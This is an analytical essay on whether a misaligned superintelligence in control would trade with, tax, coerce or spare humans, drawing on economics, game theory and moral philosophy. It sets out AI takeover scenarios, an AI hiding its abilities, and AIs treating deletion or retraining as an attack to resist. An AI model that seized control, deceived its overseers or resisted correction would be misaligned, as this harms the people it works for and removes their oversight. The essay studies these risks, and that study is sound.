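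Good behaviour is also weak evidence about final goals. A system that cared only about paperclips would still allow a shutdown during a test if it expected people to retrain it or switch it off for resisting. The weak AI in the table of invented numbers has the most to lose by acting against people, so it would behave well whether or not it cared about them.

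## Would trade with people pay better than taking what they have?

Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and people might still be useful to a much stronger AI as workers or suppliers. The value of people's cooperation, V, is what an AI gains by trading with them instead of doing the same work itself. Some economists and legal scholars think V could stay large for a long time, even if the AI were better than people at everything.

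### Hot dogs and buns

The main argument that trade would pay better rests on comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo made famous in the nineteenth century. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* with two invented countries and the hours of labour each needs to produce goods.

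| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours (18 for hot dogs and 8 for buns) and Sylvania needs 50 (30 for hot dogs and 20 for buns). If Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, Freedonia bakes 60 buns in 16 hours and makes 15 hot dogs in 9, for a total of 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours and doesn't bake any buns. Both countries eat as much as before, but Freedonia saves 1 hour and Sylvania saves 5.

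This works because the two countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. Freedonia could bake 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make one hot dog, while Sylvania could bake only 1.5. Any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog benefits both, and in the example they trade at 2. If Freedonia could insist on a price barely above 1.5, Sylvania would gain almost nothing. The economics website Econlib makes the same point about AI, that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides share the gains.

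The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to an AI that wants zinc for its paperclips. The AI might be better than people at producing zinc and still be better off leaving that work to them, because producing it would take computing power away from designing nanomachines.

### When the land is worth more than the workers

Yudkowsky's example compares trade only with each country leaving the other alone. A stronger Freedonia could also take Sylvania's land. Suppose the extra fields would let Freedonia feed itself in 22 hours, including the effort of seizing them. Taking the land would save it 4 hours, whereas trading would save only 1. The Sylvanians would have the same comparative advantage in hot dogs, but it wouldn't protect them. Europeans traded a great deal with Native Americans and still took their land. Yudkowsky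 writes that the Native Americans' labour "wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on".

Soares's other example is horses. After cars arrived, horses could still pull carts, and it probably still made sense to leave some work to them. But horses have to be fed, and once a horse's work was worth less than its keep, its owner could do better by selling it to a glue factory. The usual comparative advantage calculation leaves this out because it assumes that both sides' workers go on existing. Soares adds that the horses that remain after losing their usefulness are there because some people like them, which is K rather than V in the earlier notation.

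Unlike horses, people can learn new jobs, and as long as they own the machines, they can live on the income from them and spend it on each other's services. An AI in full control could take the machines, and people would then have to live on what the AI gave them for their work.

An hour of a person's work would have to be worth more to the AI than the energy that person uses per hour worked, which depends on how they live. A body runs on about 100 watts, so someone who works eight hours a day uses 300 watt-hours for every hour worked. At the world's present energy use, which averages about 2.5 kilowatts per person, they would use 7.5 kilowatt-hours. If the AI left people all the sunlight that reaches Earth, each of them would have about 22 megawatts, or 67 megawatt-hours for every hour worked. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could produce more of what a superintelligence wants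 from Earth's sunlight than it could produce itself, and he is surely right if an hour of work has to be worth 67 megawatt-hours. His claim is less obvious at 7.5 kilowatt-hours. Hands and brains use little energy for what they can do, and an AI that was short of good robots might find people worth feeding, though perhaps under artificial light rather than sunlight.

### Ants that clean cafeterias

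Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could do a good deal of work we would gladly pay for. Grace therefore considers it misleading to argue, as people often do, that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with us because we don't trade with ants. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about 3 dollars in sugar, or perhaps 5 with enough extra to attract them. Grace estimates that a colony of meat ants can carry off about 70 grams of a dead bandicoot in a day, which is more than the weight of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about 35 dollars an hour. Ants would have an even greater advantage inside pipes or on the outside of skyscrapers.

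According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return. An AI could tell us what it wants and what it would give us. Even a creature with no useful skills can make a deal if it understands an offer such as "leave the house and we won't kill you", because its leaving saves the stronger side the trouble of killing it.

Her figures are rough guesses, but they are enough to show that a weak creature can still be useful. She concedes that people will at some point be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us. One commenter on her essay lists what trade with ants would require: we could communicate with them with little effort, they would keep their bargains, they could do some useful job reliably, and we couldn't build anything that did the job with fewer resources. The commenter expects that a superintelligence could build such replacements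 for people. Another doubts that people would keep their bargains. If an AI told everyone to leave an area or die, most might go, but a few would devote themselves to sabotage, and the AI might decide that such bargains weren't worth offering.

Soares's reply is similar to the commenter's last test. People keep cows partly because nobody knows how to take a cow apart and turn the pieces into something more useful. An AI would stop trading with people once it was capable enough to rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

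This argument is persuasive about where the technology ends up, but it doesn't show how soon it gets there. If an AI could replace all human work before it gained full control, V would be close to zero by the time it had to decide what to do with people. If it gained control first, it would rule people it still needed for a while.

### A tax on zinc

Thompson studies that second situation. His AI is indifferent to people and wants zinc, which they own. He starts with an AI that people can still punish. They will punish theft if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating it, and an AI that expects this will buy the zinc. He then makes people's position worse step by step.

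First he supposes that the AI is too strong for people to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes all the zinc, people will move some of their production to the territory of a rival that takes less. A patient AI therefore "skims", taking little enough that people stay.

Next he supposes that people cannot leave. The AI can take everything at once, but people will then have little reason to go on producing zinc. Or it can tax them, taking a share each year and leaving them enough to make the work worthwhile. Let S be what it gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year from people who have lost the incentive to work, and T the yearly tax. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of zinc a year from now. Taxing is worth T ÷ (1 − δ) in total, and taking everything is worth S + δs ÷ (1 − δ), so the AI prefers to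 tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose seizing what people have yields S = 100 in the first period and s = 10 in each later one, while taxing them yields T = 40 every period. The AI then taxes people if its discount factor δ is at least 2/3. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. The economist Mancur Olson applied the same reasoning to human rulers, arguing that one who expects to collect taxes for years has an interest in the country's prosperity.

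People wouldn't be well off under such a ruler, which would give them nothing in return for the tax. Thompson treats slavery as a version of the same case, in which a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that they increased output, and avoid torture to the extent that it reduced output. The AI might also commit to a fixed tax rate, or to due process before it took anything, if people then produced enough extra zinc to make up for the limits on what it could take.

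The model's weakness is that it assumes the AI can't replace people. Even after taking everything, the AI still gets its zinc from the same discouraged workers. Suppose that for 500 units it could remove them and build machines that produced 50 units a year. It would lose the 40 units a year it collects in tax, so it would gain 10 units a year from the second year on. That would be worthwhile only for a very patient AI, with δ above about 0.98, so the AI would tax people only if δ were between 0.67 and 0.98. Patience therefore makes an AI more willing to replace people, even though it protects them while the AI still needs them.

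In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, so it has no interest in future taxes. His answer, borrowed from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa, is that people produce only enough zinc for their own use, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance for zinc that doesn't exist yet. Suppose this trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 8. The AI will pay if it values later gains at least 0.8 times as much as the same gains now. Otherwise it will ignore people, and they will stay poor.

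In this case, a patient AI gives people the same payoff as ordinary trade, which is the highest in the model. They do this well only because the AI can't produce the zinc itself or force people to produce it. An AI that could keep slaves would not need to pay in advance.

Thompson also considers an AI that has no use for anything people own but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests, following an argument by the economist Ronald Coase, that people could bribe it to stop and would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But they would need to offer something the AI could use, and Thompson's AI is self-sufficient. A bribe could work only if the AI could do without people but would still do slightly better with something they had.

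### Splitting a hundred dollars

People with little to sell might still get something from an AI if the AI would lose a lot by fighting them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why countries go to war when they could avoid the damage by agreeing on the likely result beforehand. In his example, two sides are dividing 100 dollars. Either can start a war, which costs each side 20 dollars and gives each a 50 percent chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 50 − 20 = 30 dollars to each side on average, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than 30.

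The same reasoning limits what people could get from an AI. Let p be the AI's chance of winning and c what the war would cost it, as a share of everything at stake. If it doesn't mind risk, it will accept no less than p − c, so the most people can keep is

1 − (p − c) = 1 − p + c.

If the AI has a 99 percent chance of winning a war but would lose 2 percent of what is at stake by fighting it, people can keep at most 3 percent. If it is certain to win, they can keep at most what it would lose by removing them (C in the earlier comparison). A deal is still possible, but the best terms people can hope for get worse as the AI gets better at fighting.

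Fearon gives two main reasons why rational opponents might fight anyway. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. If both are sure of winning, each expects 80 dollars from a war, and no division of 100 dollars will satisfy both. An AI that hid its abilities to avoid alarming people might leave them overconfident about winning.

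The other reason is that one side might have an incentive to break the agreement later. Suppose that people and an AI are evenly matched this year, as in Fearon's example, and agree to take 50 dollars each. By next year the AI is certain to win, and a war would cost it only 2 dollars. It can then demand 98 dollars, and people can do no better by fighting. If they expect this, they have reason to fight this year for an expected 30 dollars rather than accept a promise that will leave them with 2. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down and lead to war. An AI that was quickly gaining power would produce such a shift, and its promises would be hard to believe unless someone else could punish it for breaking them.

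### Would contracts help?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal remedy. They consider AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from ours. Under present law, such an AI is its developer's property, and the developer can delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein count this as an attack, because it would stop the AI from achieving its goals. They use invented payoffs:

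| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking. They both attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each.

A peace treaty wouldn't solve this, because if one side broke it and won, there might be no court left to enforce it. Giving the AI a right not to be deleted wouldn't be enough either. It takes value from people and gives it to the AI, so the AI has reason to doubt that people will respect it for long. The result also depends heavily on the numbers. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no concession would be both large enough to stop the AI from rebelling and small enough for people to prefer making it.

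Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time. Courts can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. If each gains 3 units from every trade, then after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than a successful attack would have given it. Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people less violent, though it comes from cases where neither side could hope to replace the other with machines. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

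The model is less reassuring than the figure of 1,667 makes it seem. Contracts make peace possible, but each side still does better to attack if the other attacks, so peace depends on each trusting the other not to strike first. Also, an AI that could keep what it had already earned would do better to attack once it expected fewer than 1,667 more trades, however many it had already made.

Impatience also matters, though Salib and Goldstein leave it out and remark that including it would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. But if each trade is worth slightly less than the one before, even an endless series has a finite total value, 3 ÷ (1 − δ), where δ is now the discount factor from one trade to the next. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that discounted the future by 5 percent a year would keep the peace if it traded every day, but not if it traded once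 a week.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their scheme would fail if people had nothing to offer. An AI might trade for land or metals, but only until it had bought what it wanted, so in the long run the scheme depends on the value of human labour. They expect that value to last longer than many people think, partly because of comparative advantage and partly because robots may remain clumsy at some tasks. They also accept that an AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Contracts might therefore help people until an AI has full control, but an AI that controlled the courts could cancel its contracts whenever they stopped being useful to it.

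### Barnett's settlement

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI models, thinks a misaligned AI is more likely to negotiate with people than fight them. He argues that rational parties go to war only if they are unsure of each other's strength, can't commit to a deal or can't divide what they are fighting over, and he sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between people and AIs. He still puts the chance that a misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 percent if AI transforms the world this century.

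One critic accepts that both sides would probably do better by negotiating, but argues that people might get far less than they need. They could hold out for no more than the resources the AI would use to get rid of them, and destroying the world's food supply, for example, would take far fewer resources than feeding everyone. Salib and Goldstein mention that people could set up a system to destroy resources the AI wanted if it ever took over, which would make war more damaging for the AI. The critic doubts that this would be enough, because even all the world's nuclear weapons might do too little damage to an AI that had spread widely.

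The timing of the deal would also matter, because an AI that had only just gained control would have the least to spare when people were asking for the largest share. People could live very well on a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, which is more than 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, but a ten-thousandth of what exists on Earth today would be a disaster for them. Even if everyone lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh, 8 billion people would take up about 4 percent of the world's land, and farming now uses another 34 percent.

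The critic also doubts that the promises would hold. An AI that kept getting stronger could break a deal more and more easily, and nobody can promise good behaviour on behalf of all humanity. The critic seems to describe the problem better than Barnett does, at least for an AI on its way to full control. Barnett may be right that a deal is more likely than war, but a deal that let only a small fraction of humanity survive would still be a deal. The terms could be much worse than the way most people live now and still be better for both sides than fighting.

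### Working hours

An AI that relied on a share of the zinc people mined would have reason to keep the miners fed, healthy and competent. It would have no similar reason to keep them free to argue about right and wrong, unless that freedom made them work better, as it might if cooperation depends on morality.

An AI that needed human labour, unlike a superintelligence with its own machines, would also have a use for people's time, since an hour spent in a meeting could be an hour not spent producing zinc. In the example with a yearly tax of 40 units, a daily meeting that took up one of eight working hours could reduce the tax by 5 units. The AI would gain by banning the meeting if the ban took less than 5 units to enforce and didn't make people work more slowly. So the waste argument is strongest when the AI needs human labour, which is also when trade does most to keep people alive.

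People could try to bargain for free time, as workers have often done for shorter hours. If the meeting were worth more to them than the lost zinc was to the AI, some trade would suit both. But an AI that taxed people as Thompson describes would already take nearly all it could without discouraging them from working, so they would have little left to offer.

People's other source of bargaining power is refusing to work. In Thompson's last case, the AI pays in advance only because people hold back what they could produce. One miner who stops work achieves very little, so a whole population has to agree to stop and hold each other to the agreement. Holding each other to agreements is part of moral practice. The AI could get its zinc for less by preventing people from organising. Like the Chinese censors, it could shut down a miners' union meeting but leave alone a Swedish debate about smacking,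 which would have no effect on the price of zinc.

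## Would an AI that needs people also need their morality?

An AI that taxes zinc miners loses some zinc whenever they stop work to argue about right and wrong. But the waste argument leaves out the zinc the AI might lose if they never argued, since miners who keep promises and won't put up with idlers probably dig more.

Both effects depend on the AI needing human labour. In the earlier example, a daily meeting that took up one of eight working hours cut the AI's yearly tax from 40 units to 35. If the AI bans the meeting and output per hour then falls by a fraction m, it collects 40 × (1 − m). The ban is worthwhile only if m is less than one eighth, and because enforcement also uses resources, m must be lower still. In general, banning an activity makes sense only if output per hour falls by a smaller fraction than the activity's share of working time.

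If the AI has no use for human labour, neither the time people spend on morality nor the cooperation it produces is worth anything to it. It could still save the energy people use for moral thought, but that amount is tiny. An AI might also need only some people. If it relied on a million technicians to run its power stations, it would lose no work if the other 8 billion people discussed morality all day. The argument that morality wastes time is therefore strongest for an AI that needs the work of a great many people but not whatever their morality adds to that work.

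### Hunters who share

On one evolutionary view, morality exists because it makes cooperation possible. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, illustrates this with four equally good hunter-gatherers, two who share food and two who don't. By luck, one of each pair brings home more than they can use and the other brings home nothing. The lucky sharer feeds the unlucky one, while the unlucky non-sharer starves. When the luck later turns, the sharer who had food before gets help, but the surviving non-sharer has nobody to ask and dies too. Such luck matters a great deal in practice. Among the Hadza, hunters of large game succeeded on average only once every 37 hunting days in the wet season.

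Sharing of this kind works better if people remember who helped, blame those who didn't and feel bound to return a favour. An AI that needed people to work together would have reason to want these habits to continue.

The theory fits some parts of morality better than others. Vallstrom allows that some moral feelings may have a different origin, such as disgust that protects people from disease. The Swedish mother who put her son's stone on the kitchen shelf wasn't solving an obvious problem of cooperation, since the boy could not return a kindness or punish her for hitting him. An AI might value the miners' promises to each other but see no use in the mother's change of mind.

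### Twenty tokens

Laboratory games give some idea of how much cooperation depends on people holding each other responsible. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) studied 112 students in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and could keep them or contribute some or all to a joint project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including those who had contributed nothing. If all four contributed everything, each earned 32 tokens. If one student kept all 20 while the others contributed everything, that student earned 44 and the others earned 24 each. Each student earned more by contributing nothing, whatever the others did.

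The students played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with punishment, in an order that varied by group. In the punishment version, they saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to assign penalty points. Each point took away a tenth of the other student's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30. Anyone who cared only about money would have had no reason to punish in the last round, and hardly any reason in groups that changed every round. If all the students had cared only about money, the option to punish would have made no difference.

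| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Groups reshuffled every round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Groups reshuffled every round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Students gave the heaviest punishments to those who contributed the least compared with the rest of their group. In groups that stayed together, someone who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 penalty points on average. Seven points would cut a free rider's 44 tokens to about 13, far less than the 32 each student could have had if everyone had contributed.

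Without punishment, even fairly generous people gave less and less. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes this decline to the many people who will contribute if others do, but want to contribute a little less than them. If everyone gave 90 percent of the previous round's average, an average of 10 tokens in the first round would fall to 3.9 by the tenth.

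Suppose the project stands for the zinc mine. When students couldn't punish, contributions were less than half as large. That loss is far bigger than the one eighth at which banning the meeting stops being worthwhile. But the students punished each other without a meeting, by assigning points on a computer, and the neutrally worded instructions didn't call it punishment. Miners who grew up among people who disapproved of idling might keep disapproving of it for years after the AI banned their meetings.

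The AI could also do the punishing itself. A student who keeps a token instead of contributing it gains 0.6 tokens, so a fine of slightly more than 0.6 for every token withheld would make even a completely selfish student contribute everything. This works only if whoever imposes the fine can see what each person contributes, as the students could. An AI could weigh each miner's zinc, but it might find it harder to tell whether a nurse had been patient or an engineer had kept quiet about a fault. People's sense of responsibility is therefore most useful to the AI in work it can't easily check.

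### Do people work less when someone controls them?

Supervision could have a drawback if people resent it. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in 2006 with a game between a worker and a boss. In one version, the worker had 120 units and could give any number to the boss, who received two units for each one given. Before the worker decided, the boss could require a transfer of at least 10. A selfish worker would give nothing if left free and 10 if controlled, so control should earn the boss 20 units from such a worker. But many workers gave less when the boss controlled them, and this loss could outweigh the gain from selfish ones.

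Later experiments found a weaker effect. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the version with a minimum of 10 and also found hidden costs, but called their study an unsuccessful replication. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran four more repetitions with 476 people. The hidden costs mostly appeared again, but they were usually too small to make control much less effective.

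The same people answered questions about how hard they would work in imaginary jobs, and their answers resembled those in the original study. To find out why their answers and their behaviour differed, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the game with another 228 people, who were paid the same whatever they chose. This time the hidden costs were clearly larger than the benefits of control, so people seem readier to punish a controlling boss when doing so doesn't reduce their own pay.

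An AI that supervised its workers would therefore probably lose some goodwill but gain more than it lost. But a required transfer of 10 units out of 120 is a very mild form of control. People might resent a ban on discussing how their boss treats them much more strongly, and none of these experiments imposed one.

### When force pays

An AI could go further and force people to work. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) model when employers do this. The employer first invests in what they call "guns", which include actual guns, guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts. The employer then offers a contract that pays a wage if the work succeeds and imposes a punishment if it fails. A worker who refuses gets ū − g, where ū is the value of the best alternative and g is the harm the employer can do before the worker gets away. A worker who accepts chooses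 how hard to work, and working harder makes success more likely.

Each extra unit of force (g) makes refusing one unit worse for the worker, so the employer can pay one unit less after a success. This saves the employer 0.9 units on average if the worker succeeds nine times out of ten, but only 0.5 if the worker succeeds half the time. Force is therefore worth more to an employer who wants a lot of effort, because effort makes success more likely. In the model, force raises effort, but the worker always loses more than the employer gains. Employers use more force when the product is valuable, and less when force is expensive or workers have better alternatives.

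An AI in full control could easily use force on its workers, who would have nowhere else to go. The model implies that it would use a great deal of force if it needed zinc badly enough.

In the model, employers also coerce workers more when those workers are more productive in their present job, so workers have reason not to learn skills that are useful only there. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest this is one reason coercion is common in hard, low-skilled work and relatively rare in work that needs care or skills specific to one employer. Whether an AI would use force may then depend on which jobs it still needs people for. Salib and Goldstein thought human labour might keep its value partly because robots could remain clumsy. If so, the remaining jobs might be mostly manual ones, where force works well. If the AI needed people for their judgement, it would have more reason to keep their goodwill.

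Each employer in the model has only one worker, so the model can't show whether coerced workers cooperate worse with each other. The employer also sees whether the work succeeded but not how hard the worker tried. An AI that could watch people's every movement might dictate how much effort they made, and it would then have less use for their conscience than a human employer does.

### Would people do better without moral judgement?

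Some philosophers doubt that morality helps people cooperate. Moral abolitionists want people to stop judging acts right or wrong, and to stop deliberating about whether they are. Most abolitionists are error theorists, who hold that all moral judgements are false because nothing is right or wrong. Ingram (2015) argues in *After Moral Error Theory, After Moral Realism* that even someone who believes in moral facts could be an abolitionist, because talking about those facts might not be useful.

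Ingram's main argument is that morality can make conflicts harder to resolve. People usually settle disputes by each giving something up. But a moral demand seems to apply whatever anyone wants, so someone who believes that justice is at stake may see compromise as wrongdoing. He gives the example of budget deadlocks in the US Congress, where members take their views on public spending to be morally binding as well as economically correct. He thinks they would find it easier to negotiate if they considered only their long-term interests.

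Abolitionists would replace moral judgement with prudence. People could still say that someone "should" keep a promise, meaning that keeping it was in that person's interests. The law would remain, and parents could use rewards and penalties to teach children to consider the long term. An AI could find this attractive because it could set the rewards and penalties itself and avoid an hour of moral argument a day.

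But a society that relied on prudence alone would lose some of what made Fehr and Gächter's groups work. The students who punished free riders paid for it themselves, and many of them would probably never meet the offender again. In a perfectly prudent society, nobody would do this without pay. Ingram also concedes a practical advantage of morality that the philosopher Richard Joyce has pointed out. People often fail to do what they know is good for them, and they may be more strongly motivated if they think they are obliged to do it.

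An abolitionist could reply that the students punished out of anger, which doesn't require a belief in moral facts. The philosopher Simon Blackburn uses this point against abolitionism. People who gave up morality would still disapprove of murderers and want them locked up, and he thinks moral judgement was never more than this disapproval. Ingram answers that disapproval isn't moral judgement unless it includes the sense of an inescapable demand. An AI that wanted zinc wouldn't need to settle this dispute, because it would get the same work out of the miners whether or not their anger counted as moral judgement.

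Ingram admits that he can only speculate about how often moral judgement prevents people from reaching agreement, which is an empirical question. He concludes only that abolitionism is plausible enough to take seriously. This means that an AI couldn't assume that all moral practice is useful, but it doesn't show that the AI could abolish morality without losing output.

### The parts an AI might keep

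An AI that needed workers might encourage the parts of morality that make people reliable and discourage the parts that lead them to question authority. It could teach children to be honest, work hard and keep their word, while stopping them from asking whether their taxes were fair.

Human authorities have used morality in a similar way. Ingram mentions that some opponents of women's suffrage argued that married women didn't need the vote because their husbands could judge better for them. Women who accepted this would still have had moral duties, but would have left an important part of moral judgement to their husbands. An AI that was better at reasoning than anyone alive could make a more convincing claim to know best.

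The AI might have trouble keeping the two parts separate, because people use the same methods to enforce both. Punishing people who let the group down can help keep a mine running, but it can also help sustain a strike that closes it. Fehr and Gächter compare the punishment in their experiment to how British mining communities treated supporters of the "scab union" during the 1984 strike. People boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate them, expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs, and left them to sing on their own in chapel.

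A sense of fairness causes the same difficulty. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Many people reject a split they consider unfair, though a purely prudent person would accept any amount above zero. Thompson's AI takes as much as it can without discouraging people from working, and miners with a strong sense of fairness might stop work at a lower tax than prudent miners would. The AI would do best if people were moral towards each other and merely prudent towards it.

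The AI might also need some criticism. A miner who has learned never to question instructions may say nothing when the AI's plan is about to flood the mine. The Chinese government learns about bad local officials from people's complaints. An AI could similarly welcome reports about flooding but punish complaints about the tax. While the AI depended on people, this selective control seems more likely than full toleration or an end to all moral deliberation.

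### Many values in one mind

An AI might need human morality to be intelligent, even if it didn't need human labour. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that an intelligent system needs many different values, because any realistic situation offers far too many possible courses of action to examine. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games. Living things manage because pain, hunger, fear, curiosity and many other values draw their attention to what matters. These values often conflict, which Heylighen considers an advantage. Someone walking towards food may ignore their fear until a twig cracks, and then fear takes over. He thinks an AI that cared only about paperclips would lack this flexibility and so be less intelligent.

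Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, which learn human values along with human knowledge, and that the case for instrumental convergence also fails. So for these models, he rejects premise 1 of the waste argument. He expects people and AI to form a joint intelligence in which each makes up for what the other lacks. If he is right, an AI that silenced moral disagreement would lose a source of different values.

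Heylighen's example of chess is awkward for his argument. Vallstrom mentions that the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess and Go within 24 hours by playing against itself. Winning was its only goal, and it examined only a tiny fraction of the possible games. Heylighen could reply that chess has fixed rules and the real world doesn't. But even in the real world, an AI with a single final goal could use many working rules to decide what deserves its attention. A paperclip maximiser could have something like fear of floods and something like curiosity about new alloys, and judge both by how many paperclips they led to.

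Even if an AI needed several final values, it might not need people to supply them. Heylighen's account is mainly about variety within one mind. An AI could run copies of itself with different values and let them argue, or draw on the disagreements in what people have already written, which is where he thinks present language models get their variety. A living population might still come up with ideas that neither method produced. But that would protect moral practice only if those ideas served the AI's goal better than other uses of the same resources.

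Heylighen gives one reason why people might be harder to replace. He thinks new knowledge comes from acting in the world, guided by experience and values, and that no AI could gather enough of it alone. This would make people useful as researchers and observers. But this is another argument about the value of human labour, and their usefulness would stop protecting people once the AI had robots and laboratories that did the work equally well.

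### Hume's weak creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume considers a case in which one side has no need to cooperate. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance" and can never make us feel their resentment. He thinks we would be bound by humanity to treat them gently, but not by justice. They would have no property or rights against us and would keep their possessions only for as long as we let them. For Hume, rules of justice exist because they are useful, and restraint towards creatures who could never make trouble for us would have no use.

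Fehr and Gächter's experiment shows on a small scale how much can depend on whether people can act on their resentment. In two sessions with reshuffled groups, students first played the rounds in which they could punish each other, and contributions settled at around 12 tokens. Contributions dropped in the first round without punishment and had fallen slightly below 2 by the eighth. The same students were playing, and they presumably resented free riders just as much as before.

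Vallstrom is more optimistic about very powerful AIs. He argues that they would face the same evolutionary pressure to cooperate as living things, and that sharing becomes easier as a society gets richer because extra wealth adds so little. But the hunters in his example share with people who may later feed them. A single AI in full control would have no such partners, and without competitors it would not face evolutionary pressure. He also cites evidence from the dictator game that counts against his view. In that game, one person divides a sum and the other cannot refuse, and the share people give away shrinks as the sum grows.

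Hume's creatures can at least rely on our kindness. An AI with strictly indifferent goals would feel none, so neither justice nor kindness would protect people from it. But Hume's argument is about what the strong owe the weak, and it doesn't imply that the weak would give up justice among themselves. People who meant nothing to an AI would still need to share food, keep promises and settle quarrels with each other. Their morality would be as useful to them as before, and the time they spent on it would no longer take them away from work the AI needed.

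Once the AI no longer depends on people, it loses its main reasons both to protect moral practice and to curtail it. Whether it then tolerated the practice would depend on how much danger it still saw in people's decisions and how much effort it would take to stop them.

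## What could make an AI pay a small price for people?

A superintelligence in full control might have no use for people's work, and their decisions might pose little threat to it. V and D in the earlier comparison would then be close to zero. Whether people kept the resources they live on would depend mostly on K, the weight the AI gives people or has some outside reason to give them.

A very small difference in K could decide whether an AI spares people, because sparing them would use so little of its resources. Suppose the AI would give up an extra billionth of its eventual resources by leaving people in place rather than removing them (R − C = 10⁻⁹). An AI with K = 0 would take what people live on, while one with K = 2 × 10⁻⁹ would leave them alone. Away from Earth, the two AIs might behave almost identically, building the same spacecraft and filling the same galaxies with the same machines.

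Letting people deliberate would take even fewer resources, so a smaller weight, k, would be enough to protect deliberation. But an AI could care that people were alive without caring whether they were free to argue.

### Cows and fish

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI could quite plausibly have slight concern for people, even if it had seized power against its developers' wishes. By slight concern, he means being willing to give up a tiny share of its resources so that weak creatures that already exist can get what they want. People care a little about what cows want, for example. If we only liked how cows look, we could replace them with cow-shaped objects that we found prettier. We do kill cows when it helps us with something else, but Christiano estimates that humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of weak creatures.

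As he understands Soares and Yudkowsky, they think an AI would very probably give less than a trillionth. He finds their confidence odd because humans, the only minds of comparable ability anyone has observed, are by his estimate at least a million times kinder than that.

Christiano argues that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, whatever the species itself was like. He is answering the objection that people ask about kindness only because they happen to have it, which is like painting a target around a bullet hole. He accepts that this would be a good objection if the question were whether AIs would like art.

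Yudkowsky explains human kindness by a long list of accidents. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to track favours and kinship exactly, and used empathy to predict each other. Other minds would not share this history. Christiano replies that if so many separate things can make a mind kinder, an AI will probably have its own sources of kindness. Developers train AIs to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward the AIs for treating people well. Such slight kindness also uses so few resources that there would be little pressure in training to remove it.

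Christiano finds one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped people's feelings before they were smart enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness often lowered the AI's score, training would eventually remove that kindness. Christiano doubts that kindness would lower the score in most training, but he agrees that enough training on tasks where it was a serious disadvantage would remove it.

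Soares doesn't think slight concern would be much easier to achieve than full alignment, in which an AI has the goals its designers intended. In *But why would the AI kill us*, he argues that an AI would have to enjoy having people around more than any of the puppets it could make from their atoms. A mild liking for people would not be enough if the AI liked something similar slightly more.

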